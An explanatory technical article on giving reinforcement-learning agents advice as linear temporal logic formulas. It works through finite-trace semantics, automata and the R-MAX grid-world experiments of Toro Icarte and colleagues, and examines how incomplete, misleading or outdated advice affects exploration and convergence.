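# Temporal-logic formulas as advice to learning agents, and what happens when the advice is incomplete or wrong

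## How a formula expresses an instruction and an automaton tracks it

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about a sequence of situations, such as "the agent reaches the key and later the door" or "the agent never steps on a nail". Computer scientists first used it to check that programs behave correctly. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, have since used it to instruct agents. A person writes the instruction as a formula over conditions that are true or false in each situation. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads what happens to the agent at each step and records the agent's progress in following the instruction.

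People who write instructions leave things out, make mistakes, or describe a world that has since changed. How much harm a bad formula does depends largely on how the learning algorithm uses it. A formula used only to suggest where the agent should explore does less harm than one used to block actions. Understanding why requires knowing how the agent learns, exactly what a formula means, and what the automaton does and does not record.

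### Learning from rewards

*Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) tests LTL advice in a small grid world. A room contains walls, nails, a key and a locked red door. The agent moves one square at a time in four directions, picks up the key by walking onto it, and needs the key to enter the door's square. An ordinary move earns a reward of −1 and a move onto a nail −10. Reaching the door with the key earns +1000 and ends the episode, which is one run from the starting square to the finish.

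The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts relative to present reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A state in the grid world therefore has to include both the agent's square and whether the agent holds the key, since the door opens only with the key.

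A policy π is a way of choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of the field, define the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

where V^π(s′) is the total (discounted) reward that the agent can expect from s′ onwards under π. An optimal policy is one with the highest such values. An agent that knew T and R could calculate it. A reinforcement learner usually knows neither and has to find out by acting.

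Q-learning is the best-known way to do this. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), and after each step, on which it received reward r and arrived in s′, it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose every entry starts at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. The first time the agent walks through the door with the key, the entry for that last move rises to 100. The entry for the move just before it is −0.1, because the agent made that move when the door's value was still zero. On the second successful run, this entry rises to about 9.8, while entries further back still reflect only the small penalties for walking. Information about the door spreads back one square with each successful run, and before the first success no entry contains any.

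So the agent must explore. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, it takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. In a large room, an agent moving at random may take a very long time to reach a key and then a door. Someone who knows that the key opens the door could save the agent most of that time if they had a way to tell it.

### From the advice taker to temporal logic

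The idea of improving a program by telling it things is almost as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that a person could correct just by making statements to it, without knowing much about how it worked. McCarthy observed that people instruct machines mostly with sequences of imperatives, but instruct each other mostly with declaratives, which describe the situation, and a few imperatives to say what is wanted. Imperatives run faster and require no prior knowledge in the machine, while declaratives can build on what the listener already knows, and their meaning depends much less on their order.

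Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues built the first working advice-taking system around 1981, for a card-playing agent. The advice was written in the programming language LISP. Their framework, as Najar and Chetouani summarise it, has five steps: receive the advice, convert it into an internal representation, convert that into a form the agent can use, merge it with what the agent knows, and judge what the advice was worth, which is the most important step when the advice is bad.

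Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, added advice to Q-learning. Their learner stored its estimates in a neural network. An observer watching it occasionally gave advice in a simple programming language of if-then rules and loops. Their method inserted the advice directly into the network, where later rewards could refine it. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a university lecture on another paper by the same pair, reproduces a rule for a video game: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north. Agents that received one of four such pieces of advice reached an average total reward between 1.72 and 2.01, compared with 1.32 for agents trained equally long without advice. Poor advice was supposed to "wash out" as the estimates adjusted.

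Rules of this kind recommend actions, but "get the key at some point" doesn't recommend a specific action, since the right move depends on where the agent and the walls are. Toro Icarte and colleagues raise this point about the earlier advice languages. They also apply it to a rival proposal in which the user lists subgoals in order, because "avoid nails" is not a subgoal that an agent can reach. They present their own work as the first to use LTL to advise reinforcement learners.

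Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977, in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, for verifying reactive systems, which are programs that keep responding to their surroundings. Planning researchers later used it for goals that extend over time. Its formulas originally described infinite sequences, which suits programs that never stop, but an episode that ends at a door is finite. Many AI researchers applied LTL to finite sequences without much discussion of what changed. De Giacomo and Vardi discussed the changes in 2013, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, and the definitions below are theirs.

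### What a formula means

A proposition is a basic statement that is true or false in each state. In the grid world, `key` is true when the agent is on the key's square, `door` when it is at the door, and `nail` when it is on any square with a nail. A labelling function takes a state and returns its label, which is the set of propositions true in that state. The trace is the sequence of labels for the states the agent passes through.

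Whether a formula is true depends only on the labels. If there is no proposition for puddles, no formula can refer to them. On a robot, the labelling function may be a detector attached to a camera. If the detector misses a nail, the robot can step on it and the trace will still satisfy "never step on a nail".

Formulas start from propositions and combine them with "not", "and", "next" and "until". Number the positions of a trace from 0 to its last position. Then:

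- A proposition is true at position i if the label at i contains it. "Not" and "and" have their ordinary meaning.
- `next f` is true at i if i is not the last position and f is true at i + 1.
- `f until g` is true at i if g is true at some position j, which may be i itself or any later one, and f is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

The other two operators are abbreviations. `eventually f` stands for `true until f`, and `always f` stands for `not eventually not f`. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

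A trace of four labels, `{}`, `{key}`, `{}`, `{door}`, shows how each operator behaves. The agent starts on an empty square, reaches the key, crosses another empty square and arrives at the door.

| Formula | Value at position 0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `next key` | true | position 1 has the key |
| `next door` | false | position 1 does not have the door |
| `eventually door` | true | position 3 has the door |
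| `always not nail` | true | no position has a nail |
| `always not key` | false | position 1 has the key |
| `(not door) until key` | true | the key comes at position 1, and there is no door before it |
| `key until door` | false | the door comes at position 3, but position 0 lacks the key |

The "until" operator is easy to misread. `f until g` is false if g never becomes true, however long f holds. Once g becomes true, the formula requires nothing more, so f may stop or continue. The operands are also easy to mix up. De Giacomo and Vardi swap them in their informal explanation, then put them in the right order in the formal definition. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that both students and researchers make mistakes with temporal operators.

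At the last position of a finite trace, `next f` is false for every f, even `true`. On an infinite trace, `always eventually door` means that the agent returns to the door infinitely often. On a finite trace, `eventually door` must hold even at the last position, which has no later positions, so the whole formula means only that the agent is at the door in the final state. `eventually always door` means the same thing there. Someone who took either formula from a verification textbook and gave it to an agent with finite episodes would be telling the agent only where to stop.

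### What an episode can settle before it ends

The table lists five patterns that cover many everyday instructions. In it, `f implies g` means that f is false or g is true. The two columns on the right apply to an episode still in progress.

| Instruction | Formula | Can it become true for good? | Can it become false for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid nails | `always not nail` | no | yes, at the first nail |
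| Reach the key | `eventually key` | yes, at the key | no |
| Reach the key, then the door | `eventually (key and next eventually door)` | yes, at the door, after the key | no |
| Stay away from the door until you have been at the key | `(not door) until key` | yes, at the key, if no door came before | yes, at the door, if no key came before |
| After any visit to the key, reach the door | `always (key implies eventually door)` | no | no |

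Stepping on a nail permanently refutes `always not nail`, but no number of steps without a nail confirms it, because the next square may have one. Visiting the key once confirms `eventually key` for the rest of the episode, and no number of steps without the key refutes it as long as the agent has another step to take. The symmetry is exact because `always not nail` is by definition the negation of `eventually nail`, and whatever confirms a formula refutes its negation.

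A monitor is a program that watches a trace as it grows and reports one of three verdicts on a formula. The verdict is *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the trace would make the formula true, *violated* if no continuation would, and *undecided* otherwise. When the episode ends, no continuations remain, so the formula is either true or false of the whole trace. An `always not nail` that is still undecided is then true, and an `eventually key` that is still undecided is false. The response pattern in the last row of the table stays undecided throughout the episode, because ending the trace after another visit to the key would make it false, and ending it after another visit to the door would make it true.

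"Possible continuation" here means any sequence of labels, including sequences that the room does not allow. If walls seal off the key, the monitor still reports `eventually key` as undecided up to the last step, because it uses only the formula and the trace, not a map of the room.

The formula for "the key, then the door" is weaker than it looks, because it allows an early visit to the door. For example, a trace with the door, then the key, then the door again satisfies it. This makes no difference in the grid world, where the lock keeps the agent out, but if the door were open, a user who wanted no early visit would have to add `(not door) until key`. This second formula is stronger than it looks, because it also requires the agent to get the key. If the agent visits neither the key nor the door, the formula is false at the end of the episode, although someone who said "don't go to the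 door until you have the key" might be satisfied. Adding `or always not door` makes the formula true in that case too.

### The automaton

An automaton has a finite number of states, which are separate from the states of the MDP. One is the start state, and some are accepting states. Each edge between states has a condition on labels. For each label in the trace, in order, the automaton moves along an edge whose condition the label meets.

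A deterministic automaton always has exactly one edge to follow, so it is in one state at a time. In a nondeterministic automaton, several edges or none may match a label, so tracking it means recording the set of states it could be in. The nondeterministic automaton accepts a finished trace if that set contains an accepting state.

Every LTL formula on finite traces has a nondeterministic automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, but some automata have no equivalent LTL formula. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of a two-state automaton that accepts the traces with an even number of steps, a property no LTL formula can express.

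The standard example from Toro Icarte and colleagues combines two of the patterns: get the key and then go to the door, and avoid nails throughout.

`eventually (key and next eventually door) and always not nail`

Their software translates such a formula into several small automata (two for this formula), because a single automaton for the whole formula could be very large. A trace satisfies the formula if all the automata accept it.

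The automaton for the key and the door has states u0 (start), u1 and u2 (accepting). The edge from u0 to u1 requires `key`, and the edge from u1 to u2 requires `door`. Each state also has a loop to itself that any label satisfies.

The automaton for the nails has states v0 (start) and v1 (accepting). There is a loop on v0 and an edge from v0 to v1, and both require `not nail`. No edge leaves v1. Being in v1 amounts to the hypothesis that the trace stops here; if it goes on, that hypothesis lapses and v0 supplies a fresh one. (The figure in the published paper appears to have an extra loop on v1 that any label fits. With that loop, one clean step would be enough to make the automaton accept everything afterwards. The drawing on the poster for *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work by the same group, leaves it out, correctly.)

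Suppose the agent takes six steps. It crosses an empty square, picks up the key, crosses another empty square, steps on a nail, crosses a third empty square and reaches the door.

| Step | Label | Key and door: possible states | Verdict | Nails: possible states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | u0 | undecided | v0 | undecided |
| 1 | `{}` | u0 | undecided | v0, v1 | undecided |
| 2 | `{key}` | u0, u1 | undecided | v0, v1 | undecided |
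| 3 | `{}` | u0, u1 | undecided | v0, v1 | undecided |
| 4 | `{nail}` | u0, u1 | undecided | none; reset to v0, v1 | violated |
| 5 | `{}` | u0, u1 | undecided | v0, v1 | violated |
| 6 | `{door}` | u0, u1, u2 | satisfied | v0, v1 | violated |

At step 2 the label `{key}` matches both the edge to u1 and the loop on u0, so the automaton may be in either state. At step 6 the automaton can take the edge from u1 to u2, which satisfies the key-and-door half of the instruction, but the whole formula has been violated since step 4. The agent still does well on the task's own reward, earning a total of 986 from four ordinary moves, one nail and the door.

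In step 4, the label `{nail}` matches no edge of the nails automaton, so the set of possible states becomes empty. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a dead end. Strictly, the automaton can't guide the agent for the rest of the episode, because the instruction can no longer be satisfied. But a person who advises an agent to avoid nails presumably wants it to avoid later nails too. So whenever a set becomes empty, their method restores the previous one, and the automaton continues to steer the agent away from nails.

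The drawback is that the automaton keeps no record of the violation. At steps 5 and 6, its possible states are the same as in an episode with no nail, and the "violated" in the table comes from a separate record of what happened at step 4. This hardly matters for advice, but a system that has to account for violations, or stop after one, needs that record.

The table also shows that an automaton can be in an accepting state without the verdict being "satisfied". From the first clean step on, the nails automaton can be in its accepting state v1, which means only that the trace would satisfy the formula if it stopped there. In the key-and-door automaton, u2 has a loop that accepts any label, so once the automaton can be in u2, it can stay there, and the verdict of "satisfied" is final.

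One can make any nondeterministic automaton deterministic by treating each set of possible states as a single state of a new machine. The key-and-door automaton can only reach the sets {u0}, {u0, u1} and {u0, u1, u2}, so its deterministic version has three states, which one might call "no key yet", "key, no door yet" and "done". The nails automaton gives {v0}, {v0, v1} and the empty set. These examples are small, but an automaton with n states has 2ⁿ possible sets, and a long formula can make the deterministic version unmanageably large. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, 2020) shows that this computation is exponentially faster for formulas that look backwards from the present ("the agent is at the door and was at the key before"). The user has to write them that way from the start, because translating between the two styles also takes a lot of computation.

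A deterministic automaton gives a learner memory that the MDP may lack. Suppose the instruction is to look out of the window before going to the door, and the MDP's state records only the agent's square and whether it holds the key. The state doesn't show whether the agent has already been at the window, so no policy over those states can take that into account. Pairing each MDP state with the automaton's state adds the missing information. The agent can then choose its next action from the current (enlarged) state alone, and Q-learning can proceed as before.

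### Advice, constraint, task

Nothing in a formula fixes how binding it is. `always not nail` can play three roles, and the automaton is the same in each.

As *advice*, the formula recommends behaviour, but the agent may still violate it if the rewards favour something else. Toro Icarte and colleagues stress that such advice may describe a poor way of doing things or contain outright errors. As a *constraint*, the formula excludes behaviour that the agent must avoid whatever the reward. As a *task formula*, it is the objective itself, and the agent has no separate reward. Writers do not always keep these apart. Najar and Chetouani found "advice" applied to constraints, preferences, explanations, instructions, feedback and even demonstrations. They define advice as any teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without performing the task, and they separate general advice, which the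 teacher can give before learning starts, from contextual advice, which makes sense only at a particular moment ("turn left now"). An LTL formula is general advice in this sense.

In the grid world, an agent's total reward can depend on whether it treats a formula as advice or as a constraint. With γ = 1, an ordinary move costs one point and stepping on a nail costs nine points more. If walking around the nail takes eight extra steps, the detour is better by one point and every optimal policy avoids the nail. If it takes ten, the optimal policy is to step on the nail. An agent that treats `always not nail` as advice can learn this, but an agent that treats it as a constraint always takes the detour and loses one point per episode.

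If an unbroken row of nails separates the key from the door, however, the agent with advice can still cross and collect nearly the full 1000, while the agent under a constraint never reaches the door. An agent whose task formula is the combined instruction cannot satisfy it with any sequence of moves. The automaton's final verdict is therefore the same for every policy, and gives the agent no reason to cross a single nail to reach the door rather than stand still.

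There are also good reasons to use constraints. If the hazard were a staircase instead of nails and the agent were an expensive robot, few owners would want it to learn by experience whether the warning was correct. A constraint also applies from the first step of training, when an agent given advice may still be exploring.

Advice can be incomplete or misleading, and the two problems need different repairs. *Incomplete advice* is correct but omits something the agent needs. In the room with the locked door, `eventually key` is incomplete. Every optimal policy fetches the key, so the advice rules none of them out, but the agent still has to learn about the door and the nails from rewards. *Misleading advice* recommends behaviour that no optimal policy would show. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a blatant example, a formula that sends the agent to every nail in the room. The sensible-sounding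 `always not nail` is also misleading in any room where going around the nails takes ten extra steps. Whether advice misleads therefore depends on both the formula and the environment, and the person who writes it may not know the environment well enough to tell.

*Outdated advice* was right for an environment that has since changed. Suppose somebody removes the lock from the red door, so the agent can now earn the +1000 without the key. Every successful episode used to satisfy `(not door) until key`, but an agent that follows this formula now walks to the far side of the room for a key it doesn't need. The automaton can't detect the change because it only compares the trace with the formula, and a trace that includes the unnecessary walk still satisfies it. The change shows up only in the rewards, and the agent will see it only if it sometimes goes to the door without the key.

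## Advice that steers exploration: the R-MAX grid-world study

Toro Icarte and colleagues modify R-MAX, an algorithm that explores an environment systematically, by using a formula only to choose which untried action the agent tries next. The formula does not change rewards or forbid actions, and the agent does not use it to compute its final policy.

### How R-MAX explores

Q-learning stores only the estimated values of actions. R-MAX is *model-based*, which means that the agent records what each action did, estimates the MDP from those records and computes its policy from the estimate. If n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) the number of times this led to s′, the estimates are

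$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)} \qquad\qquad \hat R(s,a) = \frac{1}{n(s,a)} \sum_{i=1}^{n(s,a)} r_i$$

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards it received on those occasions.

These formulas don't cover actions that the agent has never tried. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) treats such actions optimistically. It adds to the model a fictitious state where every action earns the highest possible reward, Rmax, for ever. Every transition (a state together with an action taken in it) starts as "unknown", and in the model an unknown transition leads straight to the fictitious state. A transition becomes "known" once the agent has tried it a set number of times, C, and the model then uses the recorded averages instead. The agent always follows the optimal policy for this model.

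At the start in the grid world, the agent's model predicts a high reward, Rmax, for all four moves. If the agent moves right, lands on an empty square and loses a point, the model no longer predicts Rmax for that move. If Rmax is large enough, the best plan in the model is nearly always to walk to the closest unknown transition and try it.

Brafman and Tennenholtz justify this with their implicit explore or exploit lemma. Over T steps, a policy that is optimal in the optimistic model either earns within α of the best achievable average reward or has a probability of at least α/Rmax of trying something unknown. This is because the model never underestimates the reward available in the real environment. If the agent earns less than the model predicted, it must have tried something for which the model assumed a fictitious high reward, and it learned from the result. There are only finitely many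 transitions to learn about, so these low-reward stretches eventually end. They prove that, with high probability, the agent gets close to the optimal average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. R-MAX's formula for the number of tries that makes a transition known includes the term (4NT·Rmax/ε)³, where N is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. With 2,500 states, T = 100, Rmax = 1,000 and ε = 1, that term comes to 10²⁷ tries of each transition. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, derive bounds for a discounted version of the problem and caution that such worst-case figures can be too conservative for the MDPs met in practice. A single try is enough in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the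 same result, and all the experiments in the 2018 paper use such environments.

Plain R-MAX does not favor the unknown transitions that are most likely to be useful. If the closest one is a move into the wall behind the agent, the agent will try it before crossing the room to a key.

### Estimating the distance to a key

"Get the key" is useless to an agent that has no idea what brings it closer to a key. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore give the agent a *background knowledge function*, written h_B(s, a, ℓ). It estimates how many more actions the agent will need, after taking action a in state s, to reach a state where ℓ is true. Here ℓ is a proposition or the negation of one. For an object in the grid they use the number of columns plus the number of rows between the agent and the object, with a correction for the direction of the move:

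$$h_B(s,a,\text{key}) = |x_{\text{agent}} - x_{\text{key}}| + |y_{\text{agent}} - y_{\text{key}}| + \Delta$$

Δ is −1 if the move points towards the key and +1 if it does not. For a negation, the estimate h_B(s, a, `not key`) is 1 if the move lands on the key's square and 0 otherwise.

The function ignores walls, so its estimate for a key on the far side of one can be badly wrong. An agent that relies on it will first try the unknown moves along the near side of the wall, because they have the lowest estimates. Each move becomes known after the agent tries it, so the agent works outwards and eventually finds the way round.

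The conditions on an automaton's edges can combine several propositions, and the method extends the estimate to them with two rules:

$$h(s,a,\,f \text{ or } g) = \min\{h(s,a,f),\ h(s,a,g)\}$$
$$h(s,a,\,f \text{ and } g) = \max\{h(s,a,f),\ h(s,a,g)\}$$

For "or", the estimate is the distance to the nearer condition, since reaching either is enough. For "and", it is the larger of the two distances, because both conditions must hold in the same state, which takes at least as long as the slower one and may take far longer. For example, the estimate for `key1 and key2` is the distance to the farther key, even though the agent can never stand on both squares at once. The rule works better for the conjunctions that matter most in these experiments, such as `not nail1 and not nail2 and not nail3`. There, the maximum is 1 if the move lands on any nail and 0 otherwise, which is the information the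 agent needs.

Toro Icarte and colleagues expected that a person could write a reasonable function of this kind by hand for many applications, or that a program could learn one. They left learning the function to future work. AdvisoRL, a later method for learning with advice that may be wrong, does not use such a function.

### The guidance and warning formulas

The background knowledge function deals with conditions that hold at a single moment, whereas advice concerns a whole episode. The automaton connects the two, because the edges out of the states it could be in show which conditions would move it forward now.

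An edge from q to q′ is *useful*, meaning that it makes progress, if q is not an accepting state and some path leads from q′ to an accepting state without passing through q. In the automaton for "the key, then the door", the edges from u0 to u1 (condition `key`) and from u1 to u2 (condition `door`) are useful. The loops are not, since each leads back to the state it left.

The *guidance formula* uses "or" to join the conditions of all useful edges out of the current possible states. For the standard advice, "get the key and then go to the door, and avoid nails", the guidance formula at the start of an episode is `key`, as Toro Icarte and colleagues show in a 2018 talk on the method. The estimate for the guidance formula, ĥ(s, a), gives each action a score, and lower scores are better.

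Taken literally, the published definition gives a different result. The nails automaton has an edge from v0, which is not accepting, to v1, which is, with the condition `not nail`. Under the definition this edge is useful, so the guidance formula should be `key or not nail`. Its estimate is 0 for every move that avoids a nail, so a step towards the key would score no better than a step away from it. Combining the two pieces of advice worked well in the experiments, so the program presumably left this edge out.

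The method uses the *warning formula* to predict dead ends, where an automaton has no edge left to follow. For each automaton, it takes the conditions on all edges out of the possible states, useful or not, and joins them with "or". It then joins the results across automata with "and". The formula is true as long as every automaton can still move, so the name is a little confusing (the talk calls it "ok"). The key-and-door automaton always has a loop that accepts any label, so it contributes only `true`. The nails automaton contributes `not nail`, which is therefore the whole warning formula for the standard advice. The set W contains all actions for which the warning formula's estimate is not 0, which here are the moves that land on a nail.

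The agent then plans a route through known territory to an unknown transition. It considers those outside W first, picks the one with the lowest ĥ and breaks ties by distance. If every unknown transition it can reach is in W, it picks from W in the same way.

On a poster for the 2017 version, Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the choice in terms of rewards, which makes the connection to R-MAX easier to see. Only the unknown transitions with the lowest score keep the optimistic reward Rmax in the model, and the others get 0. A predicted dead end adds 1,000 to a transition's score. Once the agent has tried the lowest-scoring transition, the one with the next-lowest score gets Rmax.

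### Two moves compared

Suppose the key is three squares to the right of the agent, with a nail on the first of those squares. The agent has not yet tried any move from where it stands. The table compares moving right, onto the nail, with moving up, onto an empty square.

| | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for `key` (guidance) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Estimate for `nail` | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
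| Estimate for `not nail` (warning) | 1 | 0 |
| In W? | yes | no |
| Score with the poster's penalty | 1,002 | 4 |

The agent goes up (or left or down, which also score 4). If the advice had been only "get the key and then go to the door", W would be empty and the agent would move right, because that move would have the lowest score, 2 against 4. It would step on the nail, lose 10 points instead of 1, and record the result.

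The agent would not have to repeat that move to learn from it. But coming down onto the same nail from the square above is a different transition, and the agent has no record of it. The advice to avoid nails only moves these transitions to the end of the agent's list, so once the agent has tried everything else it can reach, it will step on the nail to find out what happens.

### Why a violated formula still counts

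The warning formula gives another reason to reset an automaton after a dead end. Without the reset, once the agent had stepped on a nail, the nails automaton would have no edges to join with "or", and an empty "or" is false. The warning formula would then be `true and false`, which no action can satisfy, so W would contain every action. The method could not tell a nail from an empty square for the rest of the episode. Because the warning formula joins all the automata with "and", one nail would also disable every other automaton's warnings, even those about much worse hazards.

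The reset treats each violation as a separate lapse. That suits advice to avoid nails, since the second nail is as bad as the first, but some other instructions serve no purpose once they have been broken. For example, if a child has already opened a present, leaving it alone until the birthday achieves nothing. The formula doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of instruction, so the method applies the reset to both. When advice only affects the order of exploration, applying the reset wrongly just wastes some time.

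### The convergence theorem

The theorem in the 2018 paper covers MDPs with deterministic transitions. For any such MDP there is a number N₀ such that the algorithm finds an optimal policy if it trains for at least N₀ steps.

The proof relies on the environment being deterministic, so that trying a transition once reveals exactly what it does. The agent keeps planning towards unknown transitions as long as it can reach any, and when it can't, the program restarts it from the initial state. Because there are finitely many transitions and every episode ends after finitely many steps, the agent eventually tries every transition it can reach from the start. Its model is then exact for all of those transitions, and it computes an optimal policy from the model without using the advice. A bad formula can make the agent try transitions in a bad order, but it can't prevent the agent from trying them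 all.

The theorem gives no value for N₀, which can depend on the formula. It also implies that advice cannot reduce the total amount of exploration behind the guarantee. R-MAX can explore less if its prior knowledge instead takes the form of an upper limit on the value of each transition, an approach Strehl and colleagues analyse. If a person knows that nothing down a certain corridor can be worth more than 100 points, and the agent already has a way to earn 900, it never needs to explore the corridor. The limits must be correct, because one that is too low can permanently keep the agent from finding the best policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues don't assume that the advice is correct, so their agent can't skip any exploration because of it. Good advice can still let the agent find a good policy early.

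In the 2017 workshop version, Toro Icarte and colleagues made the stronger claim that the method converges to a near-optimal policy in non-deterministic environments too, regardless of the quality of the advice. They argued in a few lines that the agent eventually knows all reachable transitions and that the rest follows from the original R-MAX paper. In the 2018 paper, they still expect this result but say it needs further investigation.

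The paper does not explain the change, but the explore or exploit lemma suggests a reason. The lemma applies to an agent that follows the optimal policy of the optimistic model, whereas the agent with advice heads for the unknown transition with the best score, even if it can get there only through a rare accident. Suppose that transition lies beyond a gap that the agent's jump clears once in 10,000 attempts. The agent may keep jumping at the gap for a very long time, earning little reward and learning little. The lemma rules this out for plain R-MAX. An agent with advice might still end up with a near-optimal policy, but the original proof no longer shows that it does so in polynomial time.

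There is some experimental evidence from random environments, though with a different algorithm. In the talk, Toro Icarte and colleagues used a version of the nail room in which moves fail with probability 0.2, and replaced R-MAX with MBIE-EB, an algorithm by Strehl and Littman. It adds a bonus to the value of each transition that shrinks as the agent tries it more often. Advice enters with a weight α between 0 and 1. The initial value of each transition is a mixture of the optimistic value and −ĥ(s, a), and the agent then plans with

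$$\hat Q(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,\hat R(s,a) - \alpha + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where β sets the size of the bonus. With the standard advice the agent did better than without any, and it recovered from the advice to go to every nail. Toro Icarte and colleagues claim a convergence proof only for the R-MAX version in deterministic environments.

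The MBIE-EB version would need a different argument, because α doesn't shrink over time in the formula as given. With α = 0.5, an ordinary move still counts as −1, but a nail counts as −5.5 instead of −10. Suppose walking around a nail takes six extra steps, and so loses six points. Stepping on the nail loses nine extra points under the true rewards, which makes the detour better, but only 4.5 under the weighted rewards, which makes the nail better. An agent that always planned with this formula would keep stepping on the nail, however good or bad the advice was. It could avoid the problem by computing its final policy from the plain estimates.

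### One room with nails

The first R-MAX experiment used a 25 by 50 version of the nail room, with 20 independent trials for each piece of advice. Every 100 training steps, Toro Icarte and colleagues took the best policy that the agent could compute from its current model, leaving out unknown transitions, and measured how much reward it earned. They compared plain R-MAX with these formulas, and with KD and ANH combined:

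| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| K | `eventually key` | Get the key |
| KD | `eventually (key and next eventually door)` | Get the key and then go to the door |
| ANH | `always (not nail and not hole)` | Avoid nails and holes |
| N | `eventually nail1 and eventually nail2 and …` | Go to every nail |

Agents with advice quickly found a policy that followed it and then slowly improved until the policy was optimal. This held even for N, which the experimenters designed to mislead. The worse the advice, the worse the agent's early policies. (In the 2017 version the misleading advice was different: it sent the agent to a place far from any optimal path, on another map. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the results as comparable and omit them for lack of space.)

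Plain R-MAX started badly but reached an optimal policy sooner than agents with K or KD, although both formulas are correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between learning the model quickly, by exploring whatever is nearby, and moving towards promising places. An agent that always goes to the closest unknown transition learns something new on most steps. An agent with K crosses squares it already knows to try things near the key, and must return later to explore what it passed.

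The room has 1,250 squares, the agent either holds the key or does not, and there are four moves, so there are at most 10,000 transitions. The published results cover about 20,000 training steps, which is enough time for the agent to try them all. Its recovery from N is therefore what the theorem predicts for an agent with that much time to explore.

With KD as advice, the agent's early policy reaches the key and the door in the fewest possible steps but loses reward on nails. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude from this that well-meant advice could do harm as a hard constraint, but the result doesn't quite support that. An optimal policy also gets the key and then goes to the door, so requiring the agent to satisfy KD would exclude no optimal policy, and the agent could still choose the route with the fewest nails. The early policy resembles what an agent might do if KD were its task formula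 and no other reward made it avoid nails. Their general point about constraints is sound, but `always not nail`, in a room where the detour is too long, would be a better example.

### Four rooms with holes

For the second, much harder experiment, Toro Icarte and colleagues generated ten random maps, each with four 25 by 25 rooms in a row and a door between each room and the next. The agent started in the upper left corner of the first room, and the red door was in the far wall of the last. Each square had a 1/9 chance each of being a nail, a hole or a wall. An agent that fell into a hole lost 1,000 points, and the episode ended. Each room also had a key and three cookies worth 10 points each, all of them reachable. The agents trained for 50,000 steps, with five trials on each map for each piece of advice.

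Plain R-MAX never reached the last door. Neither did agents with the advice "for every key, get it and then go to a door", because they always fell into a hole first. Agents with ANH alone did better. Agents that combined ANH with the advice about keys and doors did best, with or without added advice to get all the cookies.

An agent that walks across 25 unfamiliar squares has a (8/9)²⁵ chance, or about 5%, of missing every hole by luck. Keys, doors and cookies disappear when the agent uses them, so a state has to record which ones are left. When the agent picks up a cookie, it in effect enters a fresh copy of the map, where every transition is unknown again, including those into holes it has already fallen into. The formula, unlike the learned model, applies in states the agent has never visited, because the proposition `hole` is true on the same squares in every copy.

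The twelve cookies alone give 2¹² = 4,096 copies of the map. Each copy has about 1,900 squares that are neither walls nor holes, with four moves from each, which makes roughly 32 million transitions, not counting keys and doors. In 50,000 steps an agent can try less than 0.2% of them. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results on these maps, which depend on the advice being good. Toro Icarte and colleagues report no test of a deliberately misleading formula on these maps, where it would have been most informative. Some of the advice was mildly unhelpful because it could direct the agent to cookies in a different room, but the agents coped.

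Two things make the results harder to interpret. The background knowledge function uses the coordinates of every key, door, nail and hole, so an agent with advice also had information about the map that plain R-MAX lacked. Some of the gain is due to that information rather than to the choice of formula. Also, the published rewards are relative to the best policy anyone found on each map, which may be far from optimal.

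### What recovery from bad advice costs

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe their method as robust to misleading advice. The theorem and the single-room experiment support this for the policy the agent ends up with. The claim does not cover what happens during training, which their measurements would not show. Each point on their curves is the reward of a policy the agent could compute at that stage, so the curves leave out any nails it stepped on while exploring. The theory of R-MAX has the same limitation. As Strehl and colleagues explain, guarantees of this type limit the number of steps on which the agent acts badly, but not when those steps come or how badly it acts on them.

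How much time a bad formula wastes depends on which moves it puts last. N makes the agent try moves near nails early, but it has to try them at some point anyway. `always not key` would waste more time. Every move onto the key's square would be in W, so the agent would try all the other moves available to it without the key, up to 5,000 in the single room, before picking the key up. On a four-room map, the agent would try about 15,500 transitions in the first room (some 490 squares, four moves and eight combinations of cookies), or nearly a third of the training budget, before touching the first key. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test a formula like this, but the delay follows from their rule for choosing transitions.

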